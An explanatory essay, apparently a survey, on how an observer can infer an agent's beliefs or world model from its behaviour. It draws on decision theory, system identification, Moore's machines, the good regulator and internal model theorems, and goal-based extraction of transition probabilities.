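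The calculation needs another step if the proxy changes the husband's chances. Tsakas imagines that he takes part in a drug trial without knowing it, and that his wife knows he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug instead of a placebo. She says that the chance he received the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. These average to 0.5 only if she gives recovery a 25% chance, which leads to the following probabilities:

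| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The 25% includes the benefit he may get from the drug, but the observer wants to know what she would believe if there were no trial. Tsakas assumes that the placebo doesn't change his chances of recovery. The probabilities in the placebo row add up to 0.50, and recovery accounts for 0.05 of that, so her original belief that he would recover was 10%.

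This example also shows that a direct bet on the proxy could be very misleading. If she believes he has a 10% chance of recovering, her insurance choices imply that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he doesn't. With the probabilities in the table, she would then bet as if the chance that he received the drug were 79%, although she knows it is 50%.

The method needs three assumptions that choices cannot confirm. The first is P2, which fails if the wife has private information. For example, if her husband's brother carries the gene, she may put her husband's chance of carrying it at 0.8. Her answers of 0.9 and 0.3 would then mean that she gives recovery an 83% chance, but the observer would still calculate 50%. The second assumption is that she does not care about the proxy once she knows whether her husband has recovered, but she would care if the drug had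 lasting side effects. The third is that some event, such as receiving the placebo, leaves her belief unchanged, which fails if she expects a placebo effect.

The observer can check from her answers whether she thinks the proxy and the outcome are correlated. The weaker the correlation, the more a small error in her answers changes the inferred belief. If she had answered 0.92 instead of 0.9, the inferred belief would have fallen from 50% to 48%. With answers of 0.65 and 0.55, the same 0.02 error in the first answer would have lowered it from 50% to 42%. Tsakas acknowledges that people may also find it hard to reason from outcomes that have not happened yet.

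Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics. Researchers who use one still make assumptions, but they can choose a variable for which the assumptions are plausible. If no suitable gene or trial exists, the observer can construct a proxy by asking several doctors for predictions. The observer puts a green ball in an urn for each doctor who expects a recovery and a red ball for each who doesn't, then adds some meaningless balls, half of each colour, and draws one. The wife learns that the ball is green and what share of the green balls came from doctors. She then says how likely it is that this ball came from a doctor if her husband recovers, and if he doesn't. (She shouldn't know how many meaningless balls there are, or she could work out from the share how many doctors expect him to recover.)

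### Agents who can influence what happens

In 1961 Jacques Drèze proposed studying people who can affect the events they bet on. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where generous fire cover can make homeowners careless. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion or advise against it. Her advice can set the chance of promotion anywhere between 25% and 75%. The observer sees her bets on the promotion but not her advice.

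Suppose an adviser cares only about expected money, and an employee has a 75% chance of promotion if she recommends it and a 25% chance if she advises against it. A bet that pays $100 if the employee is promoted is worth $75 to her, because she will recommend the promotion. A bet that pays $100 if the employee is passed over is also worth $75, because she will advise against it. If a coin toss decides which bet she gets and she sees the result before advising, she can match her advice to the bet and expects $75. If she sees the result only afterwards, she has a 50% chance of $100 whatever she advises, so she expects $50. She would therefore pay up to $25 to have the coin tossed early, while someone with no influence would pay nothing. Standard theory includes an axiom called "reversal of order", which requires people to be indifferent to the timing. Drèze's 1987 article *Espérance morale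 avec risque moral* weakens this axiom, and its agent chooses, for each bet, the available probabilities that give the highest expected utility.

An agent's influence over events helps separate belief from utility because it can stop a rescaling of the two from preserving the agent's ranking of bets. The rescaling is sure to preserve the ranking only if it divides every bet's expected utility by the same total, and the totals differ when the agent can choose between several sets of probabilities. Suppose an observer doubles the weight on promotion and halves the value of a dollar if the employee is promoted. The highest chance of promotion the manager can bring about changes from 75% to 86%, and the lowest from 25% to 40%. The bet on promotion is then worth 43 units (86% of 50) and the bet against it is worth 60 (60% of 100). But the manager is indifferent between the two bets, so the rescaled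 beliefs and utilities are wrong.

Baccelli proves that no such rescaling is possible if the agent can bring about enough different sets of probabilities. There must be as many sets as there are states, and none may be a weighted sum of the others. With two states, two different probabilities for one of them are enough. Drèze and Rustichini also conclude, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (2000), that identification is only partial when the agent's influence is too limited.

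Drèze's own example was an archer, who can miss a target deliberately. Suppose he can hit it with a chance of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, but his misses always go to the right three times as often as to the left. An observer could claim that he believes misses go left and right equally often. To explain his bets, the observer would add that a dollar is worth half as much to him after a miss to the left as after a hit, and one and a half times as much after a miss to the right. Both accounts fit all his bets, because he can't change how his misses divide between left and right. (The probabilities are from an example of Baccelli's.)

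Drèze assumes that exerting influence doesn't itself make the agent worse off. The method also requires that the value of a prize not depend on which bet the agent holds, an assumption that Baccelli says economists usually leave unstated. Baccelli shows that even with these assumptions, an observer can't distinguish the manager's bets from those of someone who has no influence but is unsure of the probabilities and judges every bet by the most favourable ones. The method also can't identify Mr Smith's beliefs about his wife's operation, which he can't influence, or anyone's beliefs about facts that are already settled.

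### Plans for acting on new information

Observing how an agent's choices change as she learns doesn't reveal her beliefs, because rival accounts of her beliefs and utilities still fit her choices after the beliefs in each are updated. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) adds actions that the observer can see. The agent chooses a plan that specifies what she will do and which bet she will hold for every signal she might receive. For example, a patient might choose a diet, an exercise regimen and an insurance policy for each possible result of a cholesterol test, and for the case where no result arrives.

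Suppose that *x* thousand dollars give her a utility of 100 + *x* if she stays healthy and 70 + *x*/2 if she has a heart attack. The observer doesn't know these utilities. The regimen takes effort but lowers her risk, and it lowers a high risk by more than a low one. Without insurance, she is therefore more willing to follow it after a bad test result. If she has insurance that pays $60,000 after a heart attack, her utility is 100 in either case. The regimen then takes effort without benefiting her, and she would pay the same amount to avoid it whatever the test showed.

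Karni calls this policy a constant-utility bet. The observer can recognise it because the test results no longer affect how much she minds the regimen. Another such bet pays her $10,000 if she stays healthy and $80,000 if she has a heart attack, which gives her a utility of 110 in either case. The two bets differ by $10,000 in good health and by $20,000 after a heart attack. Both differences change her utility by the same amount, so a dollar is worth half as much to her after a heart attack.

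The observer can now work out her beliefs from ordinary bets. Suppose that, without the regimen, she is indifferent between winning $1,000 if she stays healthy and winning $3,000 if she has a heart attack. She must then give herself a 60% chance of staying healthy. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases would have put that chance at 75%. In Karni's framework, the observer can test this assumption by checking whether a bet that pays the same sum in every case is a constant-utility bet.

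Karni assumes that signals change the patient's beliefs but not her tastes, and that the effort an action takes doesn't depend on the signal. Her actions must also change the probabilities, or the rescaling becomes possible again. Constant-utility bets may not exist if no sum of money could make up for a bad outcome, as many people would say of their own death. Baccelli objects that the observer often can't see the relevant actions. An insurer, for example, rarely knows whether its customers exercise.

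In 2019, the economist Jay Lu proposed a method that also uses signals but doesn't require the agent to have any influence. According to Tsakas, Lu's observer watches many choices that follow independent signals, as when a bank officer decides on loan after loan. An event that happens only once, such as the husband's recovery, provides no such record.

### Preferences under stipulated probabilities

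Another approach is to ask people to set their own beliefs aside. Baccelli explains a theorem of Karni and Schmeidler's that uses this approach. In one example, Mr Smith believes that his wife's operation has a 50% chance of success, and money would be worth half as much to him if she died.

1. The observer looks at his real bets. He is indifferent between winning $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies. His probability that she lives, times the value of a dollar in that case, must therefore be twice the corresponding product for her death.

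2. The observer asks him to rank imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery states its own probabilities, so his opinion of the operation should not affect his ranking. He is indifferent between two lotteries that both give the operation a 50% chance. One pays $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the other pays nothing if it succeeds and $200 if it fails. A dollar must therefore be worth twice as much to him if she lives.

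3. The observer divides the ratio from his bets by the ratio from the lotteries. Both are two, so he must think that success and failure are equally likely.

Mr Smith has to accept the stated probabilities, even if, as a surgeon, he thinks they are wrong. He must also rank prizes within each outcome the same way in the lotteries as in his real bets, and the observer can check whether he does.

The lotteries must vary his wife's chance of survival, because otherwise the observer could rescale his answers just as with real bets. The full ranking therefore has to include comparisons such as "$100 and she has certainly lived" against "$0 and she has certainly died". Baccelli calls these "impossible choices". Nobody can make them, because betting on the operation doesn't let a person choose whether it succeeds.

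The method helps less if his wife's death would leave Mr Smith too devastated to care about money. The observer would learn from his answers that he ignores prizes payable on her death because he would have no use for them, not because he is certain she will live. But the observer still wouldn't learn how likely he thinks she is to die.

### Are choices ever enough?

In 2015, Baccelli argued that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, at least when the agent has no influence over the events. This is partly because the downhearted Mr Smith makes the same choices as a man with different beliefs, so no further bets could tell them apart. Baccelli also describes an agent to whom *x* dollars are worth *x* in one event, −*x* in another, √*x* in a third and −√*x* in a fourth. Her preferences differ so much across these events that Baccelli knows of no theorem that could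 recover her beliefs from her choices.

Drèze's and Karni's methods are not counterexamples, because they apply only to agents with influence. The proxy method is a harder test, since the wife cannot influence her husband's recovery and each of her answers is an ordinary choice between payments. But the observer must also assume that she wouldn't care about the gene once she knew whether he had recovered. The method therefore does rely on a preference beyond choice, although a very plausible one, because nobody can offer her the outcomes being compared. It also relies on her accepting a public statistic, which is a belief rather than a preference. Baccelli is right that the observer needs something besides her choices, but a well-chosen proxy can replace a full ranking of impossible alternatives.

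Mononen's results count more directly against the claim, because they use only ordinary choices by people with no influence. These people don't maximise expected utility. Suppose a woman is so unsure of her risk of injury that she judges every insurance policy by whichever outcome would leave her worse off. She will buy cover until she would be equally well off injured or healthy, so the observer can identify a constant-utility bet from the amount she buys. Mononen proves that an observer can identify both beliefs and utilities for a wide class of people who consider a range of probabilities, as long as they are uncertain about the relative likelihood of all the states. As with the manager, the rescaling fails because the person applies different probabilities to different bets.

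Baccelli had already revised the claim along these lines in 2019. It still holds for agents who maximise expected utility and have no influence over the events. For other agents, choices can sometimes be enough to identify beliefs, assuming that a prize's value doesn't depend on which bet it comes from. But the recovered range of probabilities may reflect the person's dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. Whether her choices identify that range also depends on the range itself, which Baccelli considers a methodological failure for the project of revealing beliefs through choices.

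## What system identification says about hidden models

Engineers use system identification to work out what is inside systems they can observe only from the outside, such as heat exchangers and power grids. They feed a system inputs, record its outputs, and look for a model that would turn those inputs into those outputs. An agent's observations are its inputs and its actions are its outputs, so an observer who tries to infer its world model from them faces the same limits as these engineers.

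The standard description of an unknown system is a linear state-space model. The system has a hidden state *x*, receives an input *u* and produces an output *y*:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx*

Here *x*′ is the state one step later. In a heated room, *x* could be how much warmer the room is than the street, *u* the heater's power and *y* the reading on a gauge. Then *A* is the share of the warmth that remains after one step, *B* is how much warmth each unit of power adds, and *C* is how strongly the gauge responds to warmth. If the state has several components, *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices.

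### Different models with the same outputs

Suppose *A* = 0.5, *B* = 2 and *C* = 3. If the heater runs at a power of 1 for one step, the state rises to 2 and the output to 6, and both then halve at every step. If instead *B* = 4 and *C* = 1.5, the state rises to 4, but the output still rises to 6 and then halves at every step. The only difference is that the second model's hidden state is in units half as large, so the two models give the same output for every input.

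There is more freedom when the state has several components. An engineer could describe a room by the temperatures of its air and its walls, or by the average of the two and the difference between them. We can pick any invertible matrix *T* and replace *A* with *TAT*⁻¹, *B* with *TB* and *C* with *CT*⁻¹. The hidden state becomes *Tx*, but every output stays the same, and so do predictions of what the system will do. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) points out that this freedom is inherent in identifying state-space models. So if an agent keeps track of a room, its behaviour can't show whether it represents the two temperatures or their average and difference.

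Some parts of a system leave no trace in the data. A part of the state that no input can reach stays at rest if it starts at rest. A part that affects no output can do anything without the engineer noticing. Similarly, the woman with the umbrella may have beliefs about the weather on Jupiter, but they will never affect when she carries it.

The inputs also have to vary. Suppose the gauge shows the state directly, and the heater has been running at a power of 1 for a long time. A room with *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 1 settles at 2, and so does a room with *A* = 0.75 and *B* = 0.5. If the engineer switches the heater off, the first room falls to 1 at the next step and the second to 1.5. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to determine all the unknown numbers. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) lists persistent excitation among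 the conditions for satisfactory estimates of electrical loads. An observer who has watched an agent only when little was changing has data like those from the heater at constant power.

### Moore's machines

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked similar questions about machines with a finite number of states. Pressing a button moves such a machine to a new state, and each state shows an output, such as a lamp that is on or off.

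Moore proved that no finite series of experiments can single out one machine from all the possible ones, because some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment would tell the two apart. If a lamp has stayed off for a thousand button presses, the machine may have only one state, or it may be counting the presses and about to light up. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, concludes that observations can establish a minimum number of states for a system, but never a maximum.

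An upper limit on the number of states has to come from an assumption. If two machines with at most *n* states ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 presses will show the difference. An observer who knows that the machine has at most *n* states, and who can return it to its starting state, can therefore try every sequence of 2*n* − 1 presses and then predict all its later behaviour. Without such a limit, an agent's model of the world may always contain distinctions that have not yet affected its behaviour.

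Moore also described a machine whose starting state no experiment can determine, even though for any two of its states, some experiment can tell them apart. The lamp is off in states 1, 2 and 3. One button takes states 1 and 3 to the same new state, and the other takes states 1 and 2 to the same new state. If the machine started in state 1, the observer's first press makes it impossible to rule out either state 2 or state 3, depending on the button. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to the uncertainty principle in physics. *Computational universes* notes that the problem disappears if the observer has several identical copies of the machine and can press a different button on each. An observer can do this with a computer program, which can be copied, but not with a person.

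### Data from a system under control

In a record of an agent's behaviour, the agent has chosen the inputs, usually in response to the state. Engineers call such records closed-loop data. They can be much less informative about the environment than data from an experiment in which the experimenter chooses the inputs.

Let *x* now be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose that

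*x*′ = *ax* + *bu*.

The number *a* is how much of a deviation carries over to the next step, and *b* is how much the input changes the temperature. A controller sets *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is its gain, so it pushes harder against larger deviations. Substituting this into the equation gives

*x*′ = (*a* − *bk*)*x*.

The data therefore show only *a* − *bk*. With *k* = 1, a room with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.5 looks the same as one with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8, because every deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size in both. Any other room in which *a* is 0.7 more than *b* also looks the same. Recording more deviations doesn't help, because the input is always exactly −*x* and the observer never sees what a different input would do.

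If the observer also sees a controller with *k* = 2, they can tell the rooms apart. Deviations are multiplied by 0.2 in the first room and by −0.1 in the second, where the temperature slightly overshoots its target. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (2015) develops this method and concludes that engineers can identify a system by switching controllers while still controlling it satisfactorily. Another solution is to add a known test signal to the controller's input. An extra input of 1 raises the next temperature by 0.5 degrees in the first room and by 0.8 in the second. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) shows that external signals like this can also make networks of connected systems identifiable.

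The observer may not know the controller's gain either. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which engineers can measure the strength of a process on its own, but can't separate it from the controller's gain once the process and controller are connected. A strong heater with a low-gain controller then looks like a weak heater with a high-gain one.

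Noise can also make the estimates wrong. A controller turns up the heating whenever a draught cools the room, so heating and cold occur together in the record, and a naive analysis may underestimate the heater's effect. According to *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013), most standard algorithms of the type it surveys give biased estimates from closed-loop data.

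Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for environments whose behavior depends on the history of events. They describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. In one model of the route, lateness persists into the next period, and in another it doesn't. The planner never sends a shipment when the models' predictions differ, so a Bayesian who starts out thinking the models equally likely will still think so after any number of records. A shipment sent just after a late delivery would provide evidence for one model over the other.

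This can happen even if the agent visits every state. In another of Murjani and Patel's examples, an agent in a maze first sees a cue, "left" or "right", and can then wait or run to the end. In one model the cue shows what it will find there, and in the other the result is a coin toss. An agent that always waits will see both cues many times without learning which model is right. Murjani and Patel's algorithm takes two models and a policy, and either proves that data from this policy can't distinguish them or finds an experiment that would. In three of their four test environments, the original policy could not distinguish the models, but the algorithm found an experiment that could.

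The planner learns from the same records as the observer. A planner who wrongly believes that lateness persists will avoid the route after every late delivery and so never see the evidence against this belief. Even long experience and consistently good results therefore don't show that all of an agent's beliefs are true.

### Inferring the controller's own model

Test signals and a second controller help an observer learn about the room, but they don't help in the same way to learn the controller's own model of it, because that model may be false.

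Suppose the controller has a model with numbers *a* and *b*, and chooses the input that minimises

*qx*′² + *ru*².

Here *q* is the cost of missing the target and *r* is the cost of effort. Replacing *x*′ with *ax* + *bu* and setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives *u* = −*kx*, with

*k* = *qab* / (*r* + *qb*²).

Only the ratio *q*/*r* matters, since doubling both costs doesn't change the best input. The following controllers all have the same gain:

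| *a* | *b* | *q*/*r* | What the controller's model implies about a deviation left alone | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | It stays the same | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 1 | It grows by a quarter at each step | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | It shrinks by a quarter at each step | 0.5 |

The gain is the controller's entire policy, so an observer who has measured it can learn nothing more by disturbing the room or trying more temperatures. The identified set is large because, for any positive *b* and *q*/*r*, some value of *a* gives a gain of 0.5.

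The controller in the third row expects deviations to fade, but it dislikes them more than the others do. Here, as in the umbrella example, a change in desire offsets a change in belief. But the first two controllers have the same costs, so even an observer who knows exactly what the controller wants can't determine *a* and *b*. If *q*/*r* is 1 and *b* is positive, a gain of 0.5 implies that *a* is at least 1, so the observer can rule out a model in which deviations fade, but can't tell whether they stay the same or grow.

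Doubling the controller's weight on temperature would distinguish the first two, because their gains would rise to 0.67 and 0.56. An observer who already knew *a* and *b* could calculate *q*/*r* from the gain, a simple case of identifying a reward.

### Controllers that estimate a hidden state

Many controllers can't see the state directly. A common design keeps an estimate, written *x̂*, and corrects it whenever the measurement *y* differs from what the controller's model predicts:

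*x̂*′ = *Ax̂* + *Bu* + *L*(*y* − *Cx̂*)

*u* = −*Kx̂*

Now *A*, *B* and *C* are the controller's beliefs: how the state changes by itself, what its inputs do, and how the measurement depends on the state. *L* is how strongly the controller reacts to a surprising measurement, and *K* is how strongly it acts on its estimate. Replacing *u* with −*Kx̂* gives

*x̂*′ = (*A* − *BK* − *LC*)*x̂* + *Ly*.

Once *K* and *L* are fixed, *A*, *B* and *C* affect behaviour only through the combination *A* − *BK* − *LC*. With *K* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.4, controllers with these beliefs respond identically to every possible series of measurements:

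| *A* | *B* | *C* | *A* − *BK* − *LC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

Compared with the first controller, the second believes that the heater is weaker and that the thermometer exaggerates. The third believes that deviations grow by themselves but that the heater is stronger.

The observer can't even determine *K* and *L* separately. After a single measurement of 1, the controller's inputs are −0.2, −0.02, −0.002 and so on. The first is −*K* × *L*, and each later one is a tenth of the one before. A controller that keeps its estimate in different units could have *K* = 1 and *L* = 0.2 and produce the same inputs.

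Designers usually calculate *K* and *L* from *A*, *B* and *C*, which rules out some combinations. But the calculation also depends on the cost ratio *q*/*r* and on how noisy the designer expects the room and the thermometer to be. That makes five unknowns, and observing the behaviour gives only two numbers from which to work them out.

### The good regulator theorem

All these controllers use a model by assumption. Conant and Ashby (1970) claim to prove that a successful controller must have one. Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, is famous in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It concludes that the brain must model its environment to regulate it well. More recent writers still rely on the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which criticises the idea that computation alone can produce consciousness, accepts that the theorem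 shows regulation requires internal models.

Suppose a museum wants the light in a room to stay constant while the sky changes. A regulator sees the state of the sky, *S*, and chooses a setting for the blinds, *R*. Together they determine the light in the room, *Z*. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if it minimises the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. The proof has two steps:

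1. Suppose that under the same sky, the regulator sometimes chooses settings that lead to different amounts of light. It could reduce the entropy by always choosing the one that leads to the more common outcome overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the sky.

2. If several settings lead to this outcome, the regulator can use one of them and drop the rest. Its action is then a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

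Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this function exists. In their abstract, they claim an isomorphism, which would match states and actions one to one, but the theorem allows *h* to assign the same action to every state. If a regulator keeps the blinds closed whatever the sky looks like, the room is equally dark all day. The entropy is zero, so this regulator counts as both successful and a model of the sky. It would count as successful even if the museum wanted the room bright, because any constant outcome has zero entropy.

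The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. If two settings of the blinds give exactly the same light, a regulator that chooses between them at random is just as successful, but its action is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

Wentworth (2021) points out in the LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also assumes the regulator sees the state perfectly. A regulator that simply copied what it saw would then qualify as a model. The function *h* is just a policy, since it assigns actions to states and contains nothing about how the world responds to those actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. But an observer who already knows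 the policy learns nothing more about the agent's beliefs from the fact that *h* exists.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. It concerns controllers that must cancel a disturbance completely.

Suppose a car's cruise control tries to hold a set speed on a hill. Let *x* be the car's speed minus the target, and let *d* be the constant effect of the slope, so that *x*′ = *x* + *u* + *d*. If the slope slows the car by 1 unit at each step and the controller sets *u* = −0.5*x*, the speed settles 2 units below the target. The controller can remove this error if it also has a memory, *m*, that adds up past errors:

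*u* = −0.5*x* − *m*

*m*′ = *m* + 0.1*x*

The memory stops changing only when the car is at the target speed, and by then *m* equals *d*. Like the slope, it keeps its value unless something changes it. To cancel a sinusoidal disturbance, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises when such a copy is necessary. In the classical result, the system under control and the source of the disturbance are both linear, and their rules don't change over time. The controller must eliminate the error in the long run, even if the system differs slightly from its description. For nonlinear systems, control theorists can often build a controller with an internal model, but they have no equally general proof that a controller needs one. The copy is of the disturbance, so the cruise control needs a component that behaves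 like the hill but doesn't need a full model of the car.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version that doesn't require linearity. Here one system models another if we can map the other's states onto its own so that the two keep changing in step. The model may be much coarser than the original. This version needs four assumptions:

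1. The environment produces disturbances but does not respond to the controller or to the system under control, which engineers call the plant.
2. Wherever everything starts, the plant eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller changes without depending on what the plant does.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs with only one combined state of the environment, plant and controller.

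The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. With the fourth added, the controller models only the environment. The cruise control satisfies all four once it has reached the target speed, because each slope then corresponds to one value of the memory. But gusts of wind would violate the third assumption, because the controller would have to keep reacting to changes in speed. Baltieri and colleagues say that many control strategies violate the third and that the fourth is hard to justify in practice.

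They also stress that this kind of model is a mapping that an outside observer can draw between parts of the system. It need not correspond to a separate predictive mechanism inside the controller.

### Repairs to the good regulator theorem

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the slogan that applies to every good regulator, including those that can't see the whole state. They define a good regulator as one that can stay within a set of acceptable states forever if it starts in the right place. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently and acting on them. These beliefs specify which states are possible, but not how probable each one is.

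Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees while the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 while it is off. These beliefs fit every reading that follows. But the room soon starts alternating between 20 and 21, so another observer can also consistently say that the thermostat is certain of 20 degrees when the heater is on and of 21 when it is off.

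The theorem therefore guarantees an as-if belief, but not a unique one. The observer also chooses the agent's goal and has to know the environment to construct the interpretation. If the thermostat would work equally well in a different room, it can also be interpreted as having a model of that room. Some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop succeeds in holding a door open, so the theorem allows us to attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue.

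Ruffini takes a different approach, which measures how much information a regulator and its world share. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A regulator is good if it makes the record of what happens simpler than it would otherwise be, and Δ is the number of bits by which it does so. *M* is the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. Ruffini gives simpler programs a higher prior probability, and proves that the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times

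2^*M* × 2^−Δ.

Ruffini concludes that a regulator that greatly simplifies the record probably shares a lot of information with the world. But the bound is not evidence against simple regulators. Its sharper form, which Ruffini also gives, is halved again for each bit of the regulator's own complexity, and this reduction is always at least as large as the advantage from *M*. Blinds that are always closed share almost no information with the sky, but they are so simple that this reduction is tiny. The bound is therefore no stricter for them than for an elaborate regulator that models the sky in detail.

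The first part of Wentworth's repair gives the regulator only some evidence about the state. If the regulator maximises expected utility and never varies its actions unnecessarily, it acts the same way as one that calculates the probability of each state from the evidence and chooses its actions using only those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same for regulators that minimise entropy, and emphasises that these theorems concern inputs and outputs. They imply only that a regulator's internal structure must be able to produce this behaviour.

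The second part does constrain what the regulator stores. Suppose the woman with the umbrella studies the sky in the evening and leaves herself a note, which will be her only information about the weather in the morning. As before, she should take the umbrella if the probability of rain times *w*, which measures how bad getting wet would be, is more than 1. If *w* is always 2, the note only has to record whether the probability is above one half. But suppose *w* could be any positive number, depending on what she will be wearing, and she only finds that out in the morning. Then for any two different probabilities of rain, there is some *w* at which she should take the umbrella given one and leave it given the other, so the note has to distinguish between all the probabilities.

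Wentworth proves that under these conditions the shortest note that always leads to the best choice must contain exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports. The note can give the probabilities as percentages, odds or a colour code, so it is unique only up to its encoding, like the state of a linear model. The proof also depends on the note containing nothing superfluous, because otherwise a photograph of the sky could replace the probabilities.

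## Recovering transition probabilities from choices between goals

An observer can learn more about an agent by setting it many goals than by watching it pursue one. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well at a large enough family of goals, its choices reveal the probability of every transition in its environment, to within a known error. They present their method as the missing counterpart to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives the world model from a policy and its goals.

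The result bears on a 1991 argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in machines that react to the world without learning explicit representations of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that this approach does not make a general agent easier to train, because training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

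### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. Each sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. "Get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, like the maintenance robot's choice between fixing the machine and reporting the fault. "Eventually" sets no deadline, which matters for the proof.

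The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it has beliefs or that its preferences satisfy anything like Savage's axioms. An agent has a failure rate of *δ* if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

### How the extraction works

Suppose a warehouse robot has to get through a sticky door. When it pushes, it gets through with probability *p*, which is 0.3, and otherwise it ends up back in the corridor. The observer doesn't know *p* but can find it from the robot's choices:

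1. The observer sets the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left now, then push the door ten times and get through at most *k* times. Or it can turn right now, then push the door ten times and get through more than *k* times. Between pushes it can take as long as it likes to return to the door.

2. The observer notes which way the robot turns. Turning left rules out the second alternative and turning right rules out the first, so the turn shows which one the robot is pursuing.

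3. The observer repeats this for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finds the first *k* at which the robot turns left.

The robot can always get back to the door, because every state is reachable and there is no deadline. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on *p*, and is the chance of getting at most *k* successes, or more than *k*, in ten independent tries:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
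|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

A robot that always chooses the better alternative switches at *k* = 3, and dividing by the 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate usually isn't exact, because the robot would switch at 3 for any *p* in the identified set, which runs from about 0.26 to 0.36. With 100 tries the robot would switch at 30, which narrows the set to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

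A less competent robot may switch at the wrong value of *k*, but it won't be far off. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least 90% as good as the better one. Turning left is only 62% as good as turning right when *k* is 2, and turning right is only 54% as good as turning left when *k* is 3, so the robot must still switch at 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4.

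The observer needs only the robot's first move for each goal, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities. Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth, the proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition.

### How large the error can be

Writing *p̂* for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

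|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so ten tries give a depth of 21. For the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.097 at a depth of 51 (25 tries) and about 0.048 at a depth of 201 (100 tries). Quadrupling the number of tries halves the bound. When the failure rate is very small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus 1/*n*.

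Even an incompetent agent reveals the probabilities if its goals are deep enough. Suppose an agent's chance of success is guaranteed only to be at least a tenth of the best possible (*δ* = 0.9). The error bound is 0.145 at a depth of 201 and falls to 0.048 at a depth of 1,801. To get the lower bound, the agent has to maintain that performance on goals with 900 tries.

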